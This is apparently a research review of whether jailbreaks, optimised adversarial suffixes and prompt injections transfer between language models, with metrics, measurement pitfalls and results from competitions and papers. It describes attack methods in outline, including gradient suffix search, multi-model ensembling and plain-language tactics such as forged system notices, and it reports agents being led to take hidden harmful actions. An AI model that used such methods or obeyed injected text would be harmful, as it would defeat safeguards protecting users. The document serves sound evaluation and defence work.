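# Can Failure-Finding Strategies Learned on One Model Transfer to New Models and Domains?

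## What it means for a failure-finding strategy to transfer

Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test AI systems by trying to make them fail. A tester may spend weeks learning how to break one model before a new one arrives. The old attacks might work on the new model unchanged, or only the skill of finding attacks might carry over, or the tester might have to start again. Researchers say that an attack or a method *transfers* when it still works on a model other than the one it came from. The *source model* is the one on which someone found or trained the attack or method, and the *target model* is the one on which they then try it.

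Most of the systems in this report are language models. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers. After learning from a very large body of text, a model goes through further training that makes it a usable assistant. This includes safety training, which teaches it to decline dangerous or abusive requests.

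NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often with adversarial methods. Two common attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, the model's own user enters an input that makes the model give help it learned to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider places text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the outsider's instructions. This can work because, as NIST notes, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

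In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Language models seldom crash, so a fuzzer for them alters prompts, and a *judge*, usually another language model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. Auditing is more open-ended. An *auditor* is a system that investigates a model for unwanted behaviour without being told what the behaviour is. To test an auditor, researchers train an unwanted behaviour into a model (a *planted behaviour*) and see whether the auditor finds it. Both fuzzers and auditors can be *black-box*, with access only to the model's inputs and outputs, or *white-box*, with access to its weights and internal activity as well.

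### Five things to carry over, four gaps to cross

"The attack transferred" can mean quite different things, depending on what the tester took from the source model:

- A single input, word for word. It may be a prompt that a person wrote, or a *suffix*, a string of tokens that an optimisation program finds and the attacker appends to a request.
- A template or tactic: a reusable frame with a slot for the request, or just an idea, such as presenting the request as fiction.
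- A search procedure, such as a fuzzer, which the tester reruns on each target to find new failures there.
- An attacker policy: a model trained to produce attacks, usually by reinforcement learning. In the arrangement NIST describes, the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge's score of the answer serves as the attacker's reward.
- An auditor, with whatever habits of investigation its training or its designers gave it.

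A suffix tuned to one model's weights is largely specific to that model, so it is somewhat surprising when it works on another. A fuzzer holds almost nothing learned from any particular model, so it should run on a new one, and the useful question is how many failures it finds for a given effort. Attacker policies are harder to classify, because training against one source model could have produced a general skill at persuasion or a single narrow trick, and results on the source model alone cannot distinguish the two. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, formally distinguish an attack instance, which is one transformation of one prompt, from a jailbreaking method, which is a process that takes a model, a set of prompts and a judge and constructs such transformations. An instance can therefore fail on the target model even when the method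 can still construct others that work.

The distance between source and target also varies. The target may belong to another model family, with a different architecture, training data and developer, or it may differ in scale or generation. For instance, in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) transferred jailbreaks from models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to models with between 125 million and 1 billion. The goal or task may also change, as when a tester who has learned to extract forbidden instructions from a chatbot wants to make a coding agent leak a password.

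The last gap is the software around the model, meaning its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use. Testers can easily overlook this gap because the model itself may be identical. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, shows how large the effect can be. The prompt in its test scenario included two short passages warning the model about injected instructions. Removing both raised the success rate of attacks that people had developed against other models from 7.0% to 25.4% of 256 trials, while keeping either one held the rate near 7.0%. A new commercial model commonly differs from the old one in scale, training and surrounding software at once, so a single before-and-after comparison cannot show which difference stopped an attack.

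### Fixed and adapted transfer

In *fixed transfer*, the tester applies the unchanged input or strategy to the target and learns nothing from the target's answers. In *adapted transfer*, the tester carries over its skill but may query the target and adjust.

A strategy can fail the fixed test and pass the adapted one. Suppose a tester has forty jailbreak prompts built on the same fictional frame, and the developer of a new model has trained it against that frame. All forty fail, so fixed transfer is zero. The tester then reads the refusals, works out which element of the frame triggers them, replaces it, and has a working jailbreak after twenty queries. A beginner with the same twenty queries finds nothing, so the tester clearly carried over something useful even though none of the old prompts work.

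*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted to published defences easily got past them, despite reported attack success rates of 0%. A fixed test mostly shows whether old attacks still work. An adapted test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but with enough queries, adapting gradually becomes learning from scratch, and almost any searcher will succeed. Results should therefore include the number of queries and a comparison with an untrained searcher given the same number.

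### Measuring what survives

The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, or ASR: the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the failure sought occurs. The two denominators are not interchangeable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the version common in jailbreak research, which counts goals (a goal being one harmful request from a test set):

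ASR = goals for which at least one of up to *K* responses succeeds / goals tested

Dziemian and colleagues, who ran a public prompt-injection competition, instead divided the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts made by all participants. A model with a 5% rate on their measure could be as fragile as one with a 50% rate on the other measure.

A raw ASR on the target says little about how much the tester kept, because it has nothing to stand against. One comparison is with a strategy learned on the target directly:

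retention = transferred ASR / direct ASR

This still credits the strategy with successes that anyone would have had. Some models comply with harmful requests when a user simply asks. *Gain retained* takes those successes out of both rates by subtracting what an untrained baseline achieves on the same target:

gain retained = (transferred ASR − baseline ASR) / (direct ASR − baseline ASR)

The natural baseline for a jailbreak template is the same request without the template, and for an attacker policy it is the attacker model before its attack training, given the same number of tries.

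A hypothetical example shows why the subtraction matters. A tester develops a template on model A, then tries it unchanged on models B and C with 100 harmful requests per model.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Bare requests (baseline ASR) | 55% | 2% |
| Template from model A (transferred ASR) | 60% | 20% |
| Template developed on the target (direct ASR) | 80% | 38% |
| Retention | 0.75 | 0.53 |
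| Gain retained | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The template delivers half of the possible improvement on C but only a fifth on B, where it adds five points out of the 25 that a template made for B would add. Raw ASR is still three times as high on B as on C, and retention is also higher on B. B's 60% ASR mainly reflects how weak B is, since it complies with most of the bare requests.

Models differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 such requests to two older open models and found that Vicuna complied with 24% of them and Llama 2 with none, as judged by a language model. NIST lists the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the model on which the attacker developed the attacks as the two main factors in whether attacks transfer. A high baseline can also result from a flawed test set. Bare prompts had scored between 31%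 and 52%, depending on the model, on a collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the requests were innocuous, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

Gain retained is unstable when a directly learned strategy barely beats the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero. The ratio can be negative, and it can exceed one if the transferred strategy beats the directly learned one. Computing it requires three measurements on the target under the same judge and with the same number of tries, and a study that never trains anything on the target cannot supply one of them, the direct ASR.

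### Three measurement traps

The formulas are only as good as the rates that go into them, and three habits of measurement can distort a transfer result badly.

Testing only attacks that have already succeeded somewhere can produce a much higher success rate than counting every attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 8.5% of all attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. The organisers later reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The higher figure measures only how often proven attacks work on that model, and the pool included attacks that had originally succeeded against it. Participants could also adapt attacks that worked on one model for the next, which the organisers warn may inflate apparent transfer. Selection can be less obvious when people choose which attacks to resubmit. *CounterSteer*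 reports success rates on a second model of 4 in 88 for attacks resubmitted under one defence and 14 in 36 under another.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) combines 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and tests all 10,329 resulting inputs on each of 20 models, whether or not an input had ever worked. Even a careful definition of transfer can be confusing. Cai and colleagues count a prompt as transferable if it produces harm on both the source and the target. They describe their transfer rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that carry over, but their formula divides by all the goals tested, so an attack that fails on the source lowers the rate as much as one that works on the source but fails on the target.

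Lenient judges are another trap. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Judged by the absence of stock refusal phrases, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were passed 4. When the researchers read a set of 50 responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. (The language-model judge had no validation of its own, so 4 is not necessarily the truth either.)

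A judge that makes mistakes at a constant rate would at least distort every model alike. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when the rate varies. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

expected ASR = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses but makes different kinds of error on each. As a result, it scores one system at 46% and the other at 60%. Someone comparing a source with a target would mistake that gap for evidence about transfer.

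Attackers can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found the judges only slightly better than chance. The judges would do better on everyday traffic, because people labelled only responses that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Even so, the errors can seriously distort rankings of attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly garbled versions of a request and keeps the response the judge rates most harmful, looked like the strongest method in one comparison but came out weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. If the same judge scores both source and target, an attack that has learned to fool the judge will seem to transfer well.

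A final problem is that a single response is weak evidence of whether an attack works, because a model draws its answers at random. An input that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try succeeds at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Such an input can enter a collection of "working" attacks through one lucky draw and then fail 99 times in 100 on the model it came from. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when rerun on their own source model, so failure on a new target need not mean that the attack was specific to the old one. A single try can also miss an input that sometimes works. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 bare requests 100 times, half of the requests eventually drew a response that the language-model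 judge counted as harmful, although the model had refused them all in the main test.

Unequal numbers of tries can make a comparison meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published result in which one attack scored 89% and a rival 31%. The higher-scoring attack got 392 responses per request and needed only one to succeed, while its rival got a single response. They also found that sampling 50 responses per request from Llama 2, at a setting that makes answers unusually varied, reached 83% without a jailbreak. So if the baseline in the gain-retained formula gets fewer tries than the attack, the attack will look more effective than it is.

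Angell and colleagues sampled ten responses to every input and recorded both the average score, which they call the jailbreak's strength, and the best score, which they call its success. Judges' verdicts can also vary randomly. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of the usual one, and attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, although their test set had only ten prompts.

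Resampling the target's responses is not enough for search procedures and trained attackers, because the search itself depends on chance and a second run may find different failures. Software testers had this problem long before language models. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) found that a fuzzer's performance could vary dramatically between runs, and that 17 of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed did not report how many runs their results were based on.

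## Optimised inputs: images and text suffixes

Researchers first saw attacks transfer between image classifiers, about ten years before anyone used a suffix search to jailbreak a chatbot. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. An *adversarial example* is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The usual method for making one requires white-box access because it uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output.

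Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made adversarial images for one network and tested them on others. The images still caused errors in networks with different numbers of units and, considerably less often, in networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported that networks which misclassify the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label. Papernot and colleagues (2016) found that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of classifier, such as neural networks and decision trees.

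Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested larger networks. They altered pictures to fool four of five well-known classifiers and tried the same pictures on the fifth, leaving out each classifier in turn. The left-out classifier labelled between 0% and 6% of the pictures correctly, an ASR of at least 94% under fixed transfer (results reprinted in Goodfellow 2018, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*). The alterations were fairly large, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy was lowest, at 0% to 2%, for the three classifiers that were versions of the same architecture, ResNet. It was slightly higher for VGG-16 (6%) and GoogLeNet (5%), which had no such close relative among the sources. How closely the source and target are related matters far more in the later results on language models.

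Those figures count any wrong label as a success. Liu and colleagues found that attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label were much harder to transfer with the methods of the time. An altered picture would often fool a second classifier but seldom make it give the label the attacker had chosen. This is compatible with the earlier finding that networks agree on wrong labels, because two networks can tend to make the same mistakes even if the attacker can't control which mistakes those are. Pictures made by attacking several classifiers at once produced the chosen label on new classifiers at a high rate. They also worked against Clarifai.com, a commercial service to which the researchers had only black-box access.

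A jailbreak is more like causing a chosen error than causing any error, because the attacker gains nothing if a chatbot answers a dangerous request with nonsense. But the goal is broader than producing a single label, since many different answers would satisfy the attacker. From the image results alone, one might expect jailbreaks to transfer sometimes, but less than 94% of the time, and to transfer better when the attacker develops them on several source models together.

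### What a suffix search optimises

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the suffix search that most later work uses or modifies, called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Its goal is indirect. There are too many possible harmful answers for the attacker to specify one, so the search aims only at the first few words of the reply and tries to make the model open by agreeing. A model that has begun by agreeing will usually carry on and answer. For one request, the program looks for the suffix that minimises

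loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

where P is the probability that the source model assigns to those opening words. The program repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix, using gradients to guess which swaps will help, and keeps the swap that lowers the loss most. Tokens are discrete, so the program cannot nudge them a little at a time as it can with pixels. This makes the search harder than the one for images, and the suffixes it finds are mostly gibberish.

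To find one suffix that works on many requests, the attacker adds up the loss over all the requests. To make transfer more likely, the attacker can also add up the loss over several source models, as in the attack on four image classifiers together.

This sum includes no term for the target model. A low loss on the source models is only a proxy for success on other models, and an input can reach a lower loss without transferring better. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four models at once, its success on black-box targets rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall. They read this as a sign of overfitting to the source models. An attacker who picks the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore be discarding one that would have transferred better.

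### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 harmful requests. The researchers then tested the unchanged suffixes on commercial models with 388 other requests. The table gives the percentage of those requests that succeeded.

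| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus a plain instruction to open by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

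In their text, Zou and colleagues report success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These are close to the figures in the last row of the table, although the first two are somewhat higher. That row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined end to end. The best single suffix reached only 34.5% on GPT-4, about 26 points above the bare request and about 21 above simply telling the model to open by agreeing. The attack had more chances to succeed on PaLM 2 than on the other models, because the researchers checked eight responses to each request and needed only one to be harmful.

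Even so, a near-gibberish string optimised on small open models got past the safety training of much larger commercial ones, which nobody had reliably shown before. Adding the Guanaco models seems to have helped especially on Claude 1, where the success rate was 2.6% with the better Vicuna suffix and 37.6% with the suffix optimised on both families. With so few suffixes, some of that difference could be luck.

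GPT-3.5 was an unusually favourable target because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, making the source model in part a copy of the target. Zou and colleagues pointed this out and proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether suffixes from those copies transferred better. They also noted that the Claude chat interface seemed to filter some inputs before the model saw them. The 2.1% on Claude 2 could therefore reflect a distant relationship to Vicuna, stronger safety training or the surrounding software, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

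### How reliably does the search produce a suffix that transfers?

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search three times on each of three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. They tried the suffixes on 13 open models. Six of these, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through *preference training* for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

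The suffixes did not transfer reliably to the preference-trained models. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one of the Starling models, the average increase in success rate was zero. Some suffixes did work on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, which had no preference training. But suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had none either, so preference training cannot be the only factor. The Vicuna suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, even though it had been preference-trained.

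Meade and colleagues then used the preference-trained models as sources. Suffixes did not transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction, which is surprising for two sizes of one model. However, many of these suffixes barely worked on the models they came from. Those optimised directly on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points, and two of the three optimised on both sizes together drew no harmful response from either. A suffix that fails on its source has little to transfer, so these results are weak evidence about whether the two sizes share vulnerabilities. They are better evidence that this search works poorly on preference-trained models within the 24 hours allowed for each run.

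The two papers differ in several ways besides their choice of targets. Zou and colleagues reported the better of two suffixes, or counted a success if any of four worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three independent runs. Zou and colleagues' automatic scoring counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as harmful or harmless, and subtracted the success rate of the same requests without a suffix. They also used a less repetitive set of requests, because 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb". Their main test should have favoured transfer in one respect, because it reused the 25 requests on which they had optimised the suffixes, whereas Zou and colleagues used new ones.

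When Meade and colleagues went back to the original requests and scoring, they got similar success rates to Zou and colleagues on the open models they checked. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little to GPT-4. The two sets of results are compatible, because Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer widely, while Meade and colleagues showed that a typical run of the search does not find one. A single failed suffix is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since an attacker who can run the search many times may still find one that works.

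Meade and colleagues also showed that a model can refuse almost all bare requests and still be easy to attack with suffixes. They trained a Llama 2 base model, which had no assistant training, to imitate the safety-trained Llama 2 chat model's responses. Across five sets of harmful requests, the imitation answered harmfully 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 0% for the original. A suffix search broke the imitation within its first few steps, while the original was much slower and harder to break.

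Suffixes transfer much better to new requests than to new models. In Zou and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B, a suffix succeeded on 88% of the requests used to optimise it and on 84% of new ones. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes which broke models without preference training also worked on quite different kinds of requests, including those for hate speech. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) took suffixes optimised for one request to Mistral-7B and attached them to unrelated requests to the same model, and 51.3% of these combinations succeeded.

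### Newer targets

Suffixes from Vicuna still work well on GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which presents a stronger version of the search, reports that a single suffix from Vicuna-7B had a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Gemini Flash.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested prompt injections on newer models acting as agents, with tools for tasks such as sending email or moving money. They placed optimised tokens both before and after each injected instruction, because a suffix alone worked much less well. They optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. A program checked this by inspecting the simulated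 environment afterwards, which removes the problem of unreliable judges.

| Target model | Tokens optimised for one task | Tokens optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

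Within the Qwen family, the attack kept much of its strength on Qwen3-32B, a model eight times the size of the source. The success rate of tokens optimised for many tasks fell by about a quarter between the two models, while that of tokens tailored to one task fell by about 60%. Outside the family, the attack transferred slightly to Gemini and hardly at all to the other models.

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only on 20 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal where the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. This sensibly avoided testing attacks that had never worked, but it also raised the success rate on Qwen3-4B. The tailored tokens succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model in the transfer test, compared with 23.0% across all 80 combinations in the main experiment. The optimised tokens may also account for only some of the successes on the larger Qwen models. On Qwen3-4B,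 the injected instruction succeeded without any optimised tokens in about 25% of attempts in a simulated Slack workspace and about 20% in a simulated bank, though hardly ever in the other two settings.

GPT-5 is also hard to attack with any method in the study. The most successful attack on it, in which a second copy of GPT-5 wrote plain-language injections and revised them based on the target's responses, succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts over the 80 combinations. A transferred rate of under 2% is low in absolute terms, but so is the best available comparison. Retention on GPT-5 can't be measured, because nobody can run the same gradient-based search on it without its weights, so it could be anywhere from zero to a substantial fraction.

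*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) also found better transfer within a model family. A suffix found on a specially defended version of Llama 3 succeeded on 63.9% of prompts to a defended Llama 3.1, while suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models succeeded on none.

Some suffixes appear to transfer between model families. Wertheizer and colleagues collected 100 suffix attacks from each of 20 open models, and 36% of the 2,000 attacks succeeded against an ordinary Mistral-7B. The rate against Mistral was only 11.8% on a different set of harmful requests, with attacks from five source models. Neither figure subtracts the success rate of the same requests without suffixes. The gap between the figures shows how much the transfer rate to a single target can depend on the choice of requests and source models.

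Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) report the highest recent ASRs in *SALSA*. They trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes from a Gemma, a Qwen and a Llama 3.1 model, then used it to produce new suffixes with little compute. They tried 100 suffixes per request and counted a success if any one of them worked. The ASR was 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% on Llama 2 13B and 45% on GPT-4o. None of the training suffixes came from these target models.

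A single suffix from the generator succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama 2 13B. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance, 25 of them would succeed at least once on 72% of requests, and 100 of them on more than 99%. Rajput and Subramanyam measured 73% and 96%, so the high rate on Llama 2 is about what many weak attempts would produce. By the same arithmetic, the 45% rate on GPT-4o could come from 100 suffixes that each work about once in 170 tries.

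At rates this low, judge errors are a serious concern. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless response in 200 as harmful, 100 tries per request would produce a false success on about 39% of requests. A fair baseline would also try the bare request 100 times. This baseline can be high, since Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on Llama 2 without a jailbreak. The result on GPT-4o may still be real transfer, and it would matter to an attacker, who can easily make 100 tries. But it is not comparable with the rates for single suffixes in earlier studies.

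The comparison between generators gives some support to the earlier lesson from image classifiers that using several source models improves transfer. A rival generator trained only on Llama 2 suffixes reached 1% on GPT-4o with the same 100 tries, and 22% when its training also included suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco. The newest targets in any of these experiments are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results don't show how well suffixes would work on the models that have replaced them.

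### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. An attacker can optimise the pixels of a picture so that such a *vision-language model* agrees to harmful requests sent with the picture. There were good reasons to expect these pictures to transfer between models. Adversarial images transfer well between classifiers, some text suffixes transfer between language models, and pixels are easier to optimise than tokens.

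In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether optimised images transfer between more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built for the purpose. The images reliably jailbroke the models they were optimised on but had almost no effect on the others. Transfer did not improve when the source and target shared the same image-processing component or the same underlying language model. Optimising an image against several models at once, which had worked well for classifiers, did not generally help either. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando et al., 2024) also reports that image jailbreaks failed to transfer.

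Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between models that started out identical and were then trained on slightly different data, and between successive training checkpoints of a single model. Transfer to a chosen target also improved when they optimised an image against a larger group of models that closely resembled that target.

The images worked very well on their source models, so weak attacks cannot explain why they failed to transfer, though they might explain the failures of Llama 2 suffixes. The need to cause a specific error chosen by the attacker is not a sufficient explanation either. Text jailbreaks also need a specific error and sometimes transfer, and attacking several image classifiers at once was enough to make specific errors transfer. A theory of why attacks transfer has to explain why some images fool almost every classifier while others jailbreak almost no model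 except the one they were optimised on.

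## Plain-language attacks across frontier models

Many attackers write to a model in ordinary language instead of optimising tokens. They may pose as an administrator, describe the task as a game or forge a system notice. These tactics could work on any model that follows instructions, so there is more reason to expect transfer than with a suffix tuned to one model's weights. Attackers don't need the weights, so they can develop these attacks directly on *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. Researchers can therefore test transfer from one closed commercial model to another, which was not possible in the suffix experiments.

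### A public prompt-injection competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in late 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a computer through its screen. In each one, the participant controlled a single piece of text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without mentioning it in the final reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant had to make the agent mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked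 the action and a language model scored the reply.

Participants had advantages that real attackers often lack. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their extra filters, so the results apply to the models and not to the products people use.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding the pilot round, participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models drew between 130 and 160 participants, so these differences probably don't just reflect how many people attacked each model. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on the habits of a small group.

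### The transfer matrix

To test fixed transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and two others, but used only 2,449 of the attacks on models that cannot process images.

| Source model | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
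| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun on source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 109, 163, 182 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken Opus worked on many other models, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. At least 95 of the Qwen attacks failed on every closed model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the NIST centre that helped with the analysis, reports that attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones "but not the other way around". This fairly describes the extremes but is too strong for the models in between, since more than one in ten of the Sonnet attacks also worked on the more robust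 Opus.

Many attacks failed when rerun on their own source model, although at least half of those from the Claude and GPT models worked again. The Opus attacks may therefore have worked about as often on some other models as on Opus itself, and a transfer rate of 44% may be close to the most one could expect.

The reruns also affect the overall figure for each target. Of the 2,679 attacks, about 67 (2.5%) succeeded on Opus, and at least 22 of those must have been Opus's own attacks working again. That leaves at most about 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks from other models, or 1.7%.

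Only 44 attacks came from Opus, so each of its transfer rates has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points, even if the attacks were independent. They may not be, since several could easily be variations on one idea. They also come only from scenarios in which somebody managed to break Opus. If those scenarios were generally easier to break, attacks from them would do well on other models regardless of their source. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would remove this problem.

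Participants could carry attacks from one model to the next, so some of the Opus attacks may have started on easier models, where they would naturally work too. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but gradually refining attacks on easier models would produce much the same matrix.

The matrix also lacks an untrained baseline, such as a bare injected instruction. That baseline might be low for recent models. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which uses different agent tasks, a generic injection succeeded 0% of the time in several tests and 3.6% in another. If the competition's scenarios were similar, most of the transferred success came from the participants' skill.

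The same attacks had a 45% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model from the same developer. Gray Swan has since held at least five more rounds, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the matrix covers only the first set of models and attacks.

A low transfer rate for single attacks also offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some cases are much harder than others, and that many attempts fail for the same reason.

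### Does source robustness matter elsewhere?

Weak models are easy to break with attacks from almost anywhere, so transfer from strong models to weak ones will nearly always look better than the reverse. But the competition matrix suggests that attacks from more robust sources also work better against the same target, since nearly every model was more vulnerable to them.

An earlier Gray Swan competition had a similar result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 60,000 succeeded. Participants could attack as the agent's own user or through injected text. When the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, those that had worked against robust models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally transferred best. Models from the same developer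 also tended to share vulnerabilities. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer.

Two details of the 2025 experiment make its transfer results harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3, another source whose attacks transferred well, joined the competition late. Participants had been refining their attacks for weeks by then, so the attacks developed against o3 may have transferred well because they were more refined. The researchers also replayed each conversation up to the attacker's last message, including the source model's earlier replies. In a long conversation, the target could see an assistant that had already begun to cooperate, which probably made the attack easier. The two competitions are also not fully independent evidence, because they used the same platform and probably shared some participants.

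*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tests transfer without human attackers. An automated search developed jailbreaks on each of four open models, and the researchers replayed each successful one unchanged on the other three. The table shows the percentage that scored at least 4 on a harm scale of 0 to 5. It lists the models from least to most robust, based on how often five kinds of attack broke them.

| Source model | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
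|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

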